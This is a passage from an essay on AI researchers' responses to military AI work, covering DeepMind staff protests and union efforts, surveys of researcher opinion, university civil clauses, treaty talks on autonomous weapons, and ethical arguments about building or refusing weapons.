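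Hassabis also had a reason to stay in his job. He had told his biographer that he once wanted legal structures that would keep AI safe without relying on trust, but later decided it was more useful to build trust and have a seat "at the table". Turner objects that this seat led to no binding limits in the Pentagon contract. An internal ethics review did, however, lead Google to withdraw from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest in February. People inside the company can evidently block an obvious weapons project, but they have much less to review when a contract covers any lawful use and the customer's work is secret.

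Many of the critics supported some military work. Kalinowski said so, Turner's proposal allowed missile defence, and Kirsch displayed a Ukrainian flag beside his name. Google's protesters in 2018 had wanted the company to stay out of war altogether, but the largest letter of February 2026 asked only for the refusal of two uses. The war in Ukraine is one of several possible explanations for the narrower demand, but the signers may simply have asked for what Anthropic had already shown a company could defend. The April letter and the union campaign at DeepMind were closer to the 2018 position.

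### The union campaign at DeepMind

In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition of their union and another, Unite. The vote covered only existing union members, as Fortune (2026) noted, so it does not show what most of the laboratory's staff wanted. DeepMind pointed out that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*.

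The organisers wanted to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI and to restore the company's old promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that the organisers hoped to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory.

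Management refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The application covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles.

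John Chadfield, a national officer of the union, said managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." DeepMind said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith from the outset. Google has agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. In *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, Stan (2026) linked that decision to a new law giving unions a right of access to workplaces, so the decision is not evidence that Google has become more supportive of unions.

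By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that the union would represent 1,200 London staff. Two anonymous supporters told her they hoped more than half would take part. They wanted an agreement that would let employees refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that automates killing or helps government surveillance.

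Winning the ballot would not by itself secure that right. Under British law, compulsory recognition has traditionally required an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its choice of customers. Google could agree to discuss more, and having a recognised union would put staff in a stronger position to press for that.

A right to refuse projects also works better for some jobs than others. An engineer could decline to adapt Gemini for a particular army, but general improvements to the model reach every customer. To protect the consciences of people who make those improvements, a union would need some say over Google's contracts, which the campaign asked for in May.

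### Why about a thousand signatures failed

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018, so the 3,000 people who signed the Maven letter made up about 3.5% of the staff. By early 2026 Alphabet had about 190,000 employees, and the thousand who signed the April letter made up about 0.5%. The April letter would have needed about 6,700 signatures to match the Maven letter's share.

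The share was higher among the people who build the models. The 200 people who signed DeepMind's letter in 2024 were roughly 5% of the laboratory, which implies a staff of about 4,000. The 250 who signed the petition to Dean would be about 6% of that staff. Their true share was lower, because some worked in Google's research division and DeepMind has probably grown since, but it may still have been close to the Maven figure. Numbers can therefore be only part of the explanation.

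Fear of losing their jobs probably kept some people from signing. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' leverage. Google had also fired about 50 people over the 2024 protests. But this does not explain why managers disregarded the people who did sign.

Laura Nolan added that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher also thought automation had made a revolt like the one in 2018 harder. If so, automation mostly weakens the engineers whose work AI can already do. A few leading researchers may have gained bargaining power, since companies compete fiercely to hire them, but most of those Turner approached at Google did not use it in any way outsiders could see.

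After Maven, Google closed many of the internal forums where staff had organised. This made it much harder to reach the rest of a company of 190,000, but employees could still organise quickly within one laboratory. When Turner posted about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel, more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He then approached them privately, and with a few friends collected the 250 signatures in a day or two.

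Secrecy did more damage because it left the staff less time to act. The Maven protesters knew about a contract that was already running and would come up for renewal, so Google could meet their demand by letting it lapse. In 2026 Google did not announce its negotiations, and the April letter became public almost as the company signed. After that, Google would have had to withdraw from an agreement rather than decline to enter one. Classification will also make later protests harder, since employees may never learn about work they would object to.

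Google's managers could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the same terms, so a refusal would not have kept AI off classified networks. But other companies were also willing to take over Maven in 2018, and Google still left the project.

xAI's earlier deal did not stop OpenAI from winning tighter wording on surveillance either. OpenAI's employees had protested, though only 96 had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" by early March. Customers had also started boycotting ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot tell how much each pressure mattered, but the threat of losing customers is a plausible reason why OpenAI acted and Google did not. The DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping that people had "moved on" after the anger at OpenAI.

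The government's retaliation against Anthropic was new. Google faced no comparable punishment when it gave up Maven in 2018. By April 2026, Google's executives had seen how the government could punish a refusal, and the Pentagon's July deadline for its new contract terms was approaching. Turner warned in an internal memo that Google was especially vulnerable because it held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases. He urged the company's lawyers to support Anthropic in court, arguing that the government could otherwise use the same threat in every future negotiation. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but Google did not.

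Fear of punishment probably made refusal seem much riskier, but Google was already moving towards military work. It had spent years rebuilding its defence business and had deleted its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. The Maven protesters had asked executives to drop one contract, whereas the signers of April 2026 asked them to give up a market they had decided to enter. A petition with 6,700 names might have delayed the signing or won firmer wording, but probably would not have reversed that decision.

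## What researchers think, what universities allow, and the campaign for a treaty

Surveys can capture a wider range of views than petitions, which record only those of the people who sign. Two surveys from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine found that most machine-learning researchers opposed work on autonomous weapons, but that AI specialists were much more open to other military work. Neither can show whether the war has changed their minds. The University of Kassel in Germany removed its explicit commitment to civil research in November 2026. That month, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether the rules will be binding.

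### Two surveys from before the invasion

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed AI professionals at American companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its title combines two survey answers about the best reasons for and against working on a Pentagon project.

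| | Zhang and colleagues | Aiken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September to October 2019 | March to May 2020 |
| Respondents | 524 conference authors from many countries | 160 AI professionals in six US cities |
| Response rate | 17% | 4% |
| Main question | Do you support or oppose other researchers working on this application? | Do you feel negative, neutral or positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project? |
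| Main result | 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral, under a quarter negative |

Zhang and colleagues asked each person to rate two of three kinds of military work, chosen at random, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The average was −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 0.5 for logistics. Work on lethal autonomous weapons was strongly opposed by 58%, compared with 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. At most about 350 people rated each kind, so the 58% figure has a margin of error of at least five percentage points.

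The survey also asked people who opposed research on autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Of these opponents, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of all respondents, which implies that about 74% opposed such research at least somewhat. The share of staff who resigned from Google and OpenAI in 2026 was far lower than 31%. The comparison is rough, because those companies had not agreed to build an autonomous weapon and outsiders cannot count private threats to leave. But it is a reason to treat the 31% as a measure of how strongly respondents felt rather than a prediction of how many would leave.

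The CSET respondents look much friendlier to the armed forces, largely because CSET did not ask about autonomous weapons. Its general question covered any AI project the Pentagon might fund, and its example of a battlefield project was augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. Respondents preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield or office ones, and their most common objections concerned how the Pentagon would use the technology and the harm it might do. People who had already worked on Pentagon projects were more positive, either because experience had reassured them or because people with doubts had never applied.

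Only 4% of those invited replied, so the CSET figures could be very inaccurate. Aiken and colleagues removed any mention of defence from some invitations to test whether the subject was deterring people, and the response rate hardly changed. They still called their results a first step rather than definitive.

CSET later compared its results with *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 by the think tank RAND, and concluded that most technology professionals in both surveys were comfortable with Pentagon work. That is true of the answers to CSET's own general question only if neutral answers count as comfortable. RAND asked American AI experts about possible military uses that varied in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and the amount of human oversight. Most of the experts did not object to many of these uses.

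### Whether the war has changed opinion

To measure a change since February 2022, researchers would have to ask a similar group the same questions again. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret, because the field has grown so much that a new sample of conference authors would include many people who were still at school or university in 2019. Surveying the same people again would be better, and Zhang and colleagues recommended studies of that kind.

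More recent surveys of the general public are a poor substitute for surveys of researchers. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest, those working in the United States gave it 0.73 out of 3. The American public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey. A change in public opinion therefore may not mean that researchers' views have changed.

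Public opinion is also hard to track. Surveys have asked different people different questions, so their results do not form a trend. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, 67% of respondents to a 2015 online survey wanted an international ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, while a 2024 Japanese study found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology. In an Ipsos poll in 28 countries around the start of 2021, about 61% opposed fully autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) drew on a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, but the respondents were again members of the public rather than researchers.

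The boom in Ukrainian and Western defence start-ups shows that more engineers are doing military work. Some, like Yaroslav Azhnyuk, changed course because of the invasion, but others may always have been willing and now have more jobs to choose from. The war may well have shifted opinion in the profession, but no survey described here can show by how much.

### Civil clauses at German universities

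Some German universities have a "civil clause", which commits them to research for peaceful purposes only. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986 as a voluntary commitment (Böhm, 2026, *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*). Disputes over work with arms companies continued, so in 2015 the state of Bremen wrote the clause into its law on higher education. On 3 December 2026 two opposition parties, the CDU and the FDP, announced that they wanted to abolish the clause and would go to court. Henrike Müller, the Green politician who had proposed the 2015 law and is now the state's science minister, also wants to drop it.

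The University of Kassel's senate, in the state of Hesse, had already voted on 4 November to change its civil clause, dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reported. In July, n-tv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026) had counted Kassel among four universities in the state with such clauses. Kassel's said that research and teaching must pursue only peaceful aims and should serve civil purposes. The draft put to the vote, as Hog described it in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* (2026), no longer expressly excluded military research. It encouraged staff to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to keep in mind how hard it is to separate civil from potentially military uses.

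The senate made the change even though students had voted by 82% to keep the clause and hundreds of employees, including nearly 50 professors, had signed a petition for it, according to the staff campaign's press release, Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026). Protesters occupied a lecture hall after the senate's decision, and police cleared it early the next morning (Universität Kassel's *Kurzzeitige Hörsaalbesetzung beendet* (2026)). Stephan Theobald, an engineering professor who sits on the senate, defended the decision in the university's podcast *Zivilklausel*, stressing academic freedom and the university's right to govern itself.

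Supporters of the change also argued that nobody can now draw a clear line between civil and military research. Stefan Stache, who represents the trade union list in the senate, replied that armies have always found uses for civil goods, and that the purpose of the research is what matters. His distinction works well for contracts, because a university can tell whether an arms company is paying it to improve target recognition. It works less well for published research. A student may invent a general method for finding objects in video for a civil purpose, and the method may still end up in an attack drone, as the YOLO vision software did. A civil clause can therefore keep a university from knowingly working for an army, but it can't prevent armies from using the university's published research.

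The campaigners knew that a clause in a university's constitution needs enforcement. Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel* proposed an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university, and a clause that also covered the transfer of research to companies and government. The senate instead left more to individual researchers. That protects a professor who wants to help defend Europe against Russia, but it does less for a doctoral student who objects, because the professor usually chooses the project.

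### Research funders and professional codes

The European Union has long separated civil from military research. Horizon Europe, its main research programme until 2027, pays only for work focused on civil applications. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed opening the successor programme, due to start in 2028, to research with both civil and military uses. This could affect many laboratories more than a civil clause would, because the best-funded calls may favour work with a defence use. Groups that depend on European grants could then feel pressure to do such work, even if nobody orders them to.

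The EU already pays for weapons research through a separate European Defence Fund. The 2021 regulation that created the fund bars it from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. The regulation exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The ban is narrower than the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, but a company that ignores it cannot get the grant, whereas a signer who broke the pledge risked only embarrassment.

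Professional codes leave engineers far more room. The codes of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, and the IEEE, a larger society for electrical and electronic engineers, do not forbid work on weapons. The ACM's 2018 code tells members to avoid harm. If harm is an intended part of a system, those responsible must make sure it is ethically justified and keep it to a minimum. Under the code, members may also need to blow the whistle if managers ignore a risk. The IEEE requires members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first and to disclose dangers promptly.

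An engineer who builds guided drones for Ukraine and one who resigns from Google over its Pentagon contract could both claim to be following the ACM code, because they disagree about which harm is justified. The code is more useful on narrower questions. An engineer who knows that recognition software confuses civilian minibuses with military vehicles has a clear duty to report it, whatever they think of the war. But expulsion is a weak threat, because programmers can work without belonging to either society.

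### The argument that autonomous weapons threaten AI research

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons would make wars more likely, even on the optimistic assumption that they harm no more civilians than human soldiers do. They reasoned that a government that loses fewer soldiers faces less political backlash for starting a war. They also warned that weaker countries that could no longer inflict casualties on an invading army might turn to terrorism.

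They argue that if autonomous weapons become central to national defence, machine learning will become a critical defence technology. Governments will then try to keep it from rivals by censoring papers, refusing visas and restricting what researchers may discuss with foreign colleagues. In their view, these measures will damage the field without stopping the weapons, because the software is already public and the hardware is ordinary.

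Later evidence supports the paper's last step. Its example was the V-Bat, a drone made by the American company Shield AI. The drone's onboard computer matched an Nvidia module capable of 100 trillion operations a second, and the US threshold for restricting chip exports was 48 times higher. Two years later, investigators in Zaporizhzhia found small Nvidia computers of the same family in the wreckage of Russian drones.

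The paper also mentions Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led China's rocket programme after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War. Restrictions on people can therefore spread knowledge as well as contain it.

The evidence for the second step is weaker. The United States had already barred some Chinese researchers and blocked exports of advanced chips, but those policies reflect a much wider rivalry over AI and might have been adopted even without autonomous weapons. The claim about wars also does not fit the war in Ukraine well. Russia invaded with a largely human army and kept attacking despite enormous losses, so the prospect of casualties did not restrain its government. It might still restrain governments that answer to voters.

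Simmons-Edler and colleagues wanted universities to supervise military funding as closely as many supervise industry funding, and to say publicly which military projects they would accept. They did not ask universities to refuse all military funding. They recommended securing trained weapons models and military datasets rather than basic research. Ukraine already protects its battlefield footage similarly.

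One objection is that a country may need autonomous weapons to deter an enemy that has them. The paper accepts this in the extreme case where an aggressive power has built weapons that nothing else can counter. But it argues that this was far from certain to happen, and that the harm to research would occur even if people kept strict control of the weapons.

In a follow-up paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College and three colleagues argued that AI researchers should help write the rules because they understand how AI fails. They proposed extra oversight for any system that needs machine learning to work and that contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if a person approves each attack.

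Unlike the Pentagon's definition, this one covers Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants for officers to approve. It also excludes a weapon that the Pentagon's covers, the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s that finds and attacks radars by itself, because simple tracking behaves predictably. The new definition is arguably more useful to engineers, since it is based on where errors come from rather than on when a person presses a button.

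The 2025 paper favoured a standing international forum, which would keep updating technical standards, over a fixed treaty. States would join voluntarily and test their own weapons, so they would not have to reveal secrets. That makes agreement easier, but outsiders would have to trust each army's account of its results. The paper did call for binding bans in a few cases, above all on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.

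It also raised a danger that most researchers have probably not considered. Under the laws of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and their colleagues warned that nobody has settled how this applies to data centres, models or the people who build them, and they asked governments to clarify it.

### The campaign for a treaty

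Technologists were among the first to ask for international rules. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group founded by roboticists and other academics, called for limits on armed robots in 2010. The coalition Stop Killer Robots followed in 2013. A year later, the British group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", which researchers used in their 2015 open letter.

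Researchers have also put pressure on one another. In 2018, AI researchers from 30 countries threatened to boycott KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over a new centre that combined academic and military research. They called off the boycott after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST had much more to lose from a boycott than an arms company would, because universities depend on foreign colleagues for joint papers, visits and reputation.

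Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Their review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to settle whether to negotiate binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement.

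Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations. Just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference instead asked experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, leaving open whether it will carry any legal obligations. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and Bot Mutiny both treated this as a failure, while The Science Diplomat saw some progress. There was a little progress, because the experts are now supposed to write an instrument, whereas their previous task was only to agree on elements that one might contain.

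A binding treaty would matter more to engineers in 2026 than it would have in 2018. Under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" contracts, the law now sets most of the limits that company rules used to set. If the United States joined a treaty that required human control over attacks, using AI to attack without that control would become unlawful, and the same contracts would no longer permit it. A treaty would also answer the replaceability argument better than any resignation, at least in countries that obeyed it, because rival companies there could not legally take over the work.

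The prospects are poor, though. Russia can block the text again in 2028, and so can the United States. The convention's best precedent is its 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before any army relied on them. But Russia and Ukraine already depend on drones that guide themselves to a target, and both are testing drones that choose their own targets.

States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind Russia. Such a ban can also weaken when a neighbour stays outside it. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

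## Does the war in Ukraine change what a researcher should do?

Russia's invasion is a strong reason to build weapons for Ukraine, because a country under attack has a right to defend itself, but a much weaker reason to supply a general-purpose model to the Pentagon or to publish drone software that anyone can copy. Philosophers were debating most of the underlying questions well before 2022. The war has since provided evidence on some factual points, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what a weapons designer is responsible for.

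### Five arguments for taking part

Each argument combines a claim about the facts with a claim about values, and a reply can attack either.

| Argument | Factual premise | Moral premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Ukraine is under attack and cannot resist without weapons | A country under attack may defend itself, and others may help | Engineers may build weapons for Ukraine |
| Precision | Guided weapons expose fewer soldiers and hit fewer bystanders | Armies should fight in ways that put fewer people at risk | Engineers may build guided weapons |
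| Jamming | Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone | A defender may let software act when no person can | Engineers may build drones that attack without a link |
| Replaceability | Someone else, perhaps less careful, will do the work | What matters is the difference a choice makes | A careful engineer should take the job |
| Rivalry | Autocracies will build these weapons anyway | Their victory would be worse than the risks of building | Engineers in democracies should help their armed forces |

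Yaroslav Azhnyuk and other Ukrainian founders rely on the argument from defence. The strongest reply comes from John Forge, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, who distinguishes making a weapon from designing one. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he accepts that Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany. But Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design to suppress uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Other people can copy a design for decades, even after the first tanks wear out. Since no designer can foresee every use, Forge concludes that nobody should design weapons.

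Forge used to be less strict. *The Morality of weapons research* (2004) allowed exceptions given strong assurance that the results would serve only as a just means in a just cause. Three years later, *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* suggested that scientists should do weapons research only while their country faces an immediate threat, a condition Ukraine would meet. Forge's later ban is also stricter than his own principle requires. He holds that people may provide a new means of harm if they have good reason to believe it will prevent at least as much harm. A guidance module could pass that test even if somebody eventually misused it, yet Forge wants every use to be just. Uncertainty about later uses is a reason to estimate their harm on the high side, but it does not show that the harm always outweighs the good.

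The roboticist Ronald Arkin and Forge's opponent in the debate, Jai Galliott, make the argument from precision. Galliott asks why a weapon could not recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort a strike that someone had ordered. Forge replies that precision spares only the people an attacker wants to spare. If a bridge stands near a hospital, an attacker will prefer a guided bomb whether the target is the bridge or the hospital. UN reports of drone pilots deliberately attacking Ukrainian civilians support his reply.

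Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that an army may use autonomous weapons only if civilians on the other side face less risk of wrongful death than they would from human soldiers, and only if that risk is as low as technology allows. A lower total number of deaths is not enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and reduces deaths to 20. Another reduces deaths to 11 but makes the risk five times higher for a million people, who could fairly object. By the same reasoning, an army may not make its own soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether self-guiding drones in Ukraine pass this test.

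Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, predicted in *Killer Robots* (2007) that enemies would attack the radio link between a weapon and its human overseer, and that armies would then want weapons that need no overseer. Sparrow opposed such weapons, but the founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone, whose quadcopters could reportedly find targets after losing their link, seems to accept jamming as a reason to build them. Jamming usually does not justify letting a drone select its own target, because a person can still choose the target if the drone has terminal guidance or a fibre-optic cable. Armies have to choose between autonomous selection and no attack only when a drone loses contact before anyone has found a target. Even then, military usefulness does not settle how much risk civilians should bear.

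Galliott also warns that a "less reputable manufacturer" may take over if responsible ones withdraw. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar point about a rival, presumably xAI. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours once used this kind of reasoning to defend taking potentially harmful jobs, and later apologised for oversimplifying it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that an employer may not fill the post, or may have to hire someone much less capable. And even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the rest is still large. Simpson and Müller add that the landmine treaty shows it is not inevitable that everyone will build a weapon once they can.

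Dario Amodei and Azhnyuk, among others, argue that democracies must not fall behind. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that once one country can deploy weapons that work without human oversight, all the others have a powerful incentive to do the same. But generals in Moscow and Beijing can reason the same way, and the resulting race may leave everyone less safe. The argument also doesn't justify every contract. Even if a democracy may need autonomous weapons to stop an enemy's, as Galliott argues, it doesn't follow that it needs an "any lawful use" clause from every AI company. Galliott even suggests that a designer may sometimes do wrong by refusing work that the public has approved. But voters choose a government rather than its individual weapons projects, and many democracies allow even conscripts to refuse to fight for reasons of conscience.

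### Five arguments for refusing or setting conditions

| Argument | Factual premise | Moral premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Weapons technology reaches every side | Designers answer for uses they can foresee | Do not create it, or do not publish it |
| General-purpose models | Improvements reach every customer, including armies fighting unjust wars | People should not contribute to unjust wars | Refuse military customers, or limit what they may do |
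| Empty approval | People tend to approve what software proposes | Killing requires a real human judgement | Do not treat approval alone as a safeguard |
| Responsibility | Nobody can fully predict or control an autonomous weapon | Somebody must be able to answer for every death in war | Do not build such weapons |
| Easier wars | Leaders start wars more readily if few of their own soldiers will die | It is wrong to make unjust wars more likely | Do not build weapons that replace soldiers |

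The signers of the 2015 open letter predicted that autonomous weapons would spread to dictators and terrorists. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) shows that free software has already spread in this way. Islamic State has used open-source software with commercial drones, and Ukrainian companies build attack drones with Betaflight, a free flight-control program. The best reply to this concern is that the Russian and Ukrainian armies already use most of this technology, so it is too late to keep it from them. An engineer who withholds one more ordinary guidance program therefore denies Russia little and may deny Ukraine something it needs. This reply is much weaker for new methods that Russia does not yet have.

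The DeepMind staff who opposed all military contracts in 2024 worried about general-purpose models. Trusilo (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argues that developers can reasonably foresee the use of civilian AI in conflicts. They could reduce their responsibility by testing their systems from several perspectives, hiding watermarks in a model's weights, and monitoring and reporting conflict-related uses. A watermark might help identify a model found in a weapon, but it would not prevent the attack. Companies have also struggled to monitor anything on classified networks.

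Forge, who opposes all weapons research, nevertheless offers one reply when he argues that designers are responsible for the main purpose of what they design. On this view, the designer of a truck is not responsible if a terrorist drives it into a crowd. A language model is more like a truck than a rifle. The comparison is less convincing after a company signs a contract with an army, because the company has then chosen to supply the military use.

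Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "nonsensical" because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the AI. He also said that it changes nothing when an operator disagrees with the software and turns out to be right, but that goes too far, since a pilot who rightly refuses to attack may save a life. Sparrow gave a better example, a fighter pilot who sees only icons that a computer has labelled as friend or foe and so has little basis for an independent decision. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns that operators may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled.

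A person's approval is worth more when they have more time and information. An FPV pilot with clear live video can judge a target far better than an Israeli officer who spends 20 seconds on a name. This argument supports demanding enough time and independent evidence for each decision, rather than refusing all military work.

Sparrow's best-known argument is about responsibility. He imagines an aircraft whose software deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not have predicted the decision, the commander did not control it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Since a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

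Simpson and Müller reply that commanders who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings those children commit, and that the same applies to commanders who deploy robots. They compare a weapon to a bridge. A public authority decides how reliable the bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers respect the weight limit. For a weapon, the authority would set the highest acceptable rate of attacks on civilians, engineers would have to keep the weapon within that limit, and commanders would have to use it only in suitable conditions. Nobody would be to blame for any civilian deaths caused by errors that the standard did not require anyone to prevent. Schulzke also rejects Sparrow's conclusion in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

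These replies work well for today's drones, which are far simpler than the aircraft Sparrow imagined. Sparrow himself accepted that existing systems were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The practical difficulty is finding evidence of who was at fault, especially when the software is encrypted.

The claim that safer soldiers make wars easier to start also appeared in the 2015 letter, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues developed it in 2024. Galliott answers that fear of casualties also stops governments from intervening in humanitarian crises, so autonomous weapons could make some justified interventions more likely. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The claim about safer soldiers is a weak objection to arming Ukraine, which did not choose its war, but it applies much more to engineers in a country like the United States, which can often decide whether to fight.

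### What difference one engineer makes

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned down the job, her replacement would have saved nine, so by taking it she saves only one more life a week. The harm a person adds by taking a job can be calculated the same way, by subtracting the harm a replacement would have done.

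Suppose a harmful project will run for *T* months if an engineer takes part. If the engineer refuses, the employer finds a replacement with probability *r*, after a delay of *d* months. The replacement's version does *k* times as much harm each month, so *k* is above 1 if the replacement is less careful. The project still ends on the original date, and it never starts if the employer finds nobody. Refusing then prevents this share of the expected harm:

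1 − *r* × *k* × (1 − *d*/*T*)

Suppose an employer has a 50% chance of replacing a specialist on a 20-month project, and the replacement would be equally careful and start after five months. The share is then 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.75, or 62.5%. The table compares this specialist with other illustrative cases.

| Who refuses | Chance of replacement | Delay | Replacement's harm per month | Effect on total harm |
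|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare specialist | 50% | 5 months | The same | Falls by 62.5% |
| An ordinary engineer | 95% | 1 month | The same | Falls by about 10% |
| An ordinary engineer with a careless replacement | 95% | 1 month | 30% more | Rises by about 17% |
| Most specialists together | 20% | 10 months | 30% more | Falls by 87% |

Refusing matters most when the employer cannot easily replace the person who refuses, either because the skill is rare or because others refuse too. It matters much less when competitors are ready to take the work, as they were when Anthropic lost its classified work. For an ordinary engineer, refusing would increase the harm if the replacement's work did just 11% more harm each month.

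A careful engineer does less harm than whoever would replace them only if the job involves decisions that affect harm, such as how certain the software must be before it marks someone as a target. An engineer who makes a model run faster has no such decisions. Few engineers have as much control over what they make as Oskar Schindler, whom MacAskill cites as an example. Schindler deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

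The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many replacements there might be. Its figures imply that about 55% of respondents both opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons and would avoid it themselves, so the other 45% might be willing. The answers predate the invasion, but they suggest that an employer could fill most ordinary posts, though perhaps not a very specialised one.

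The formula also applies to benefits. If a project would save lives, the share is the good lost when the engineer refuses. A specialist with rare skills could therefore do serious harm by turning down a Ukrainian air-defence company.

Comparing a researcher only with their replacement leaves out the effects on other employers. The replacement leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and Todd (2012) showed in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that this chain complicates the comparison. If a researcher leaves Google for another company that supplies the Pentagon, for example, the Pentagon may lose nothing. Refusing can also have effects years later. According to Wain-Hobson's *Nuclear Parallels*, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. He did not stop the atomic bomb, but he became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons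 and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

### Complicity without making a difference

An action can be wrong even if the outcome would be the same without it. 80,000 Hours gives the example that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it would still be wrong for another person to shoot the victim first.

*Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) describes a case closer to a large company, in which hundreds of criminals donate money to hire an assassin and together give far more than the assassin costs. No single donation makes any difference, yet each donor seems to share responsibility for the murder. The philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward argues that this is because people who cooperate towards a goal can become liable for what others do on their behalf. Another philosopher, Christopher Kutz, bases complicity on the intention to take part.

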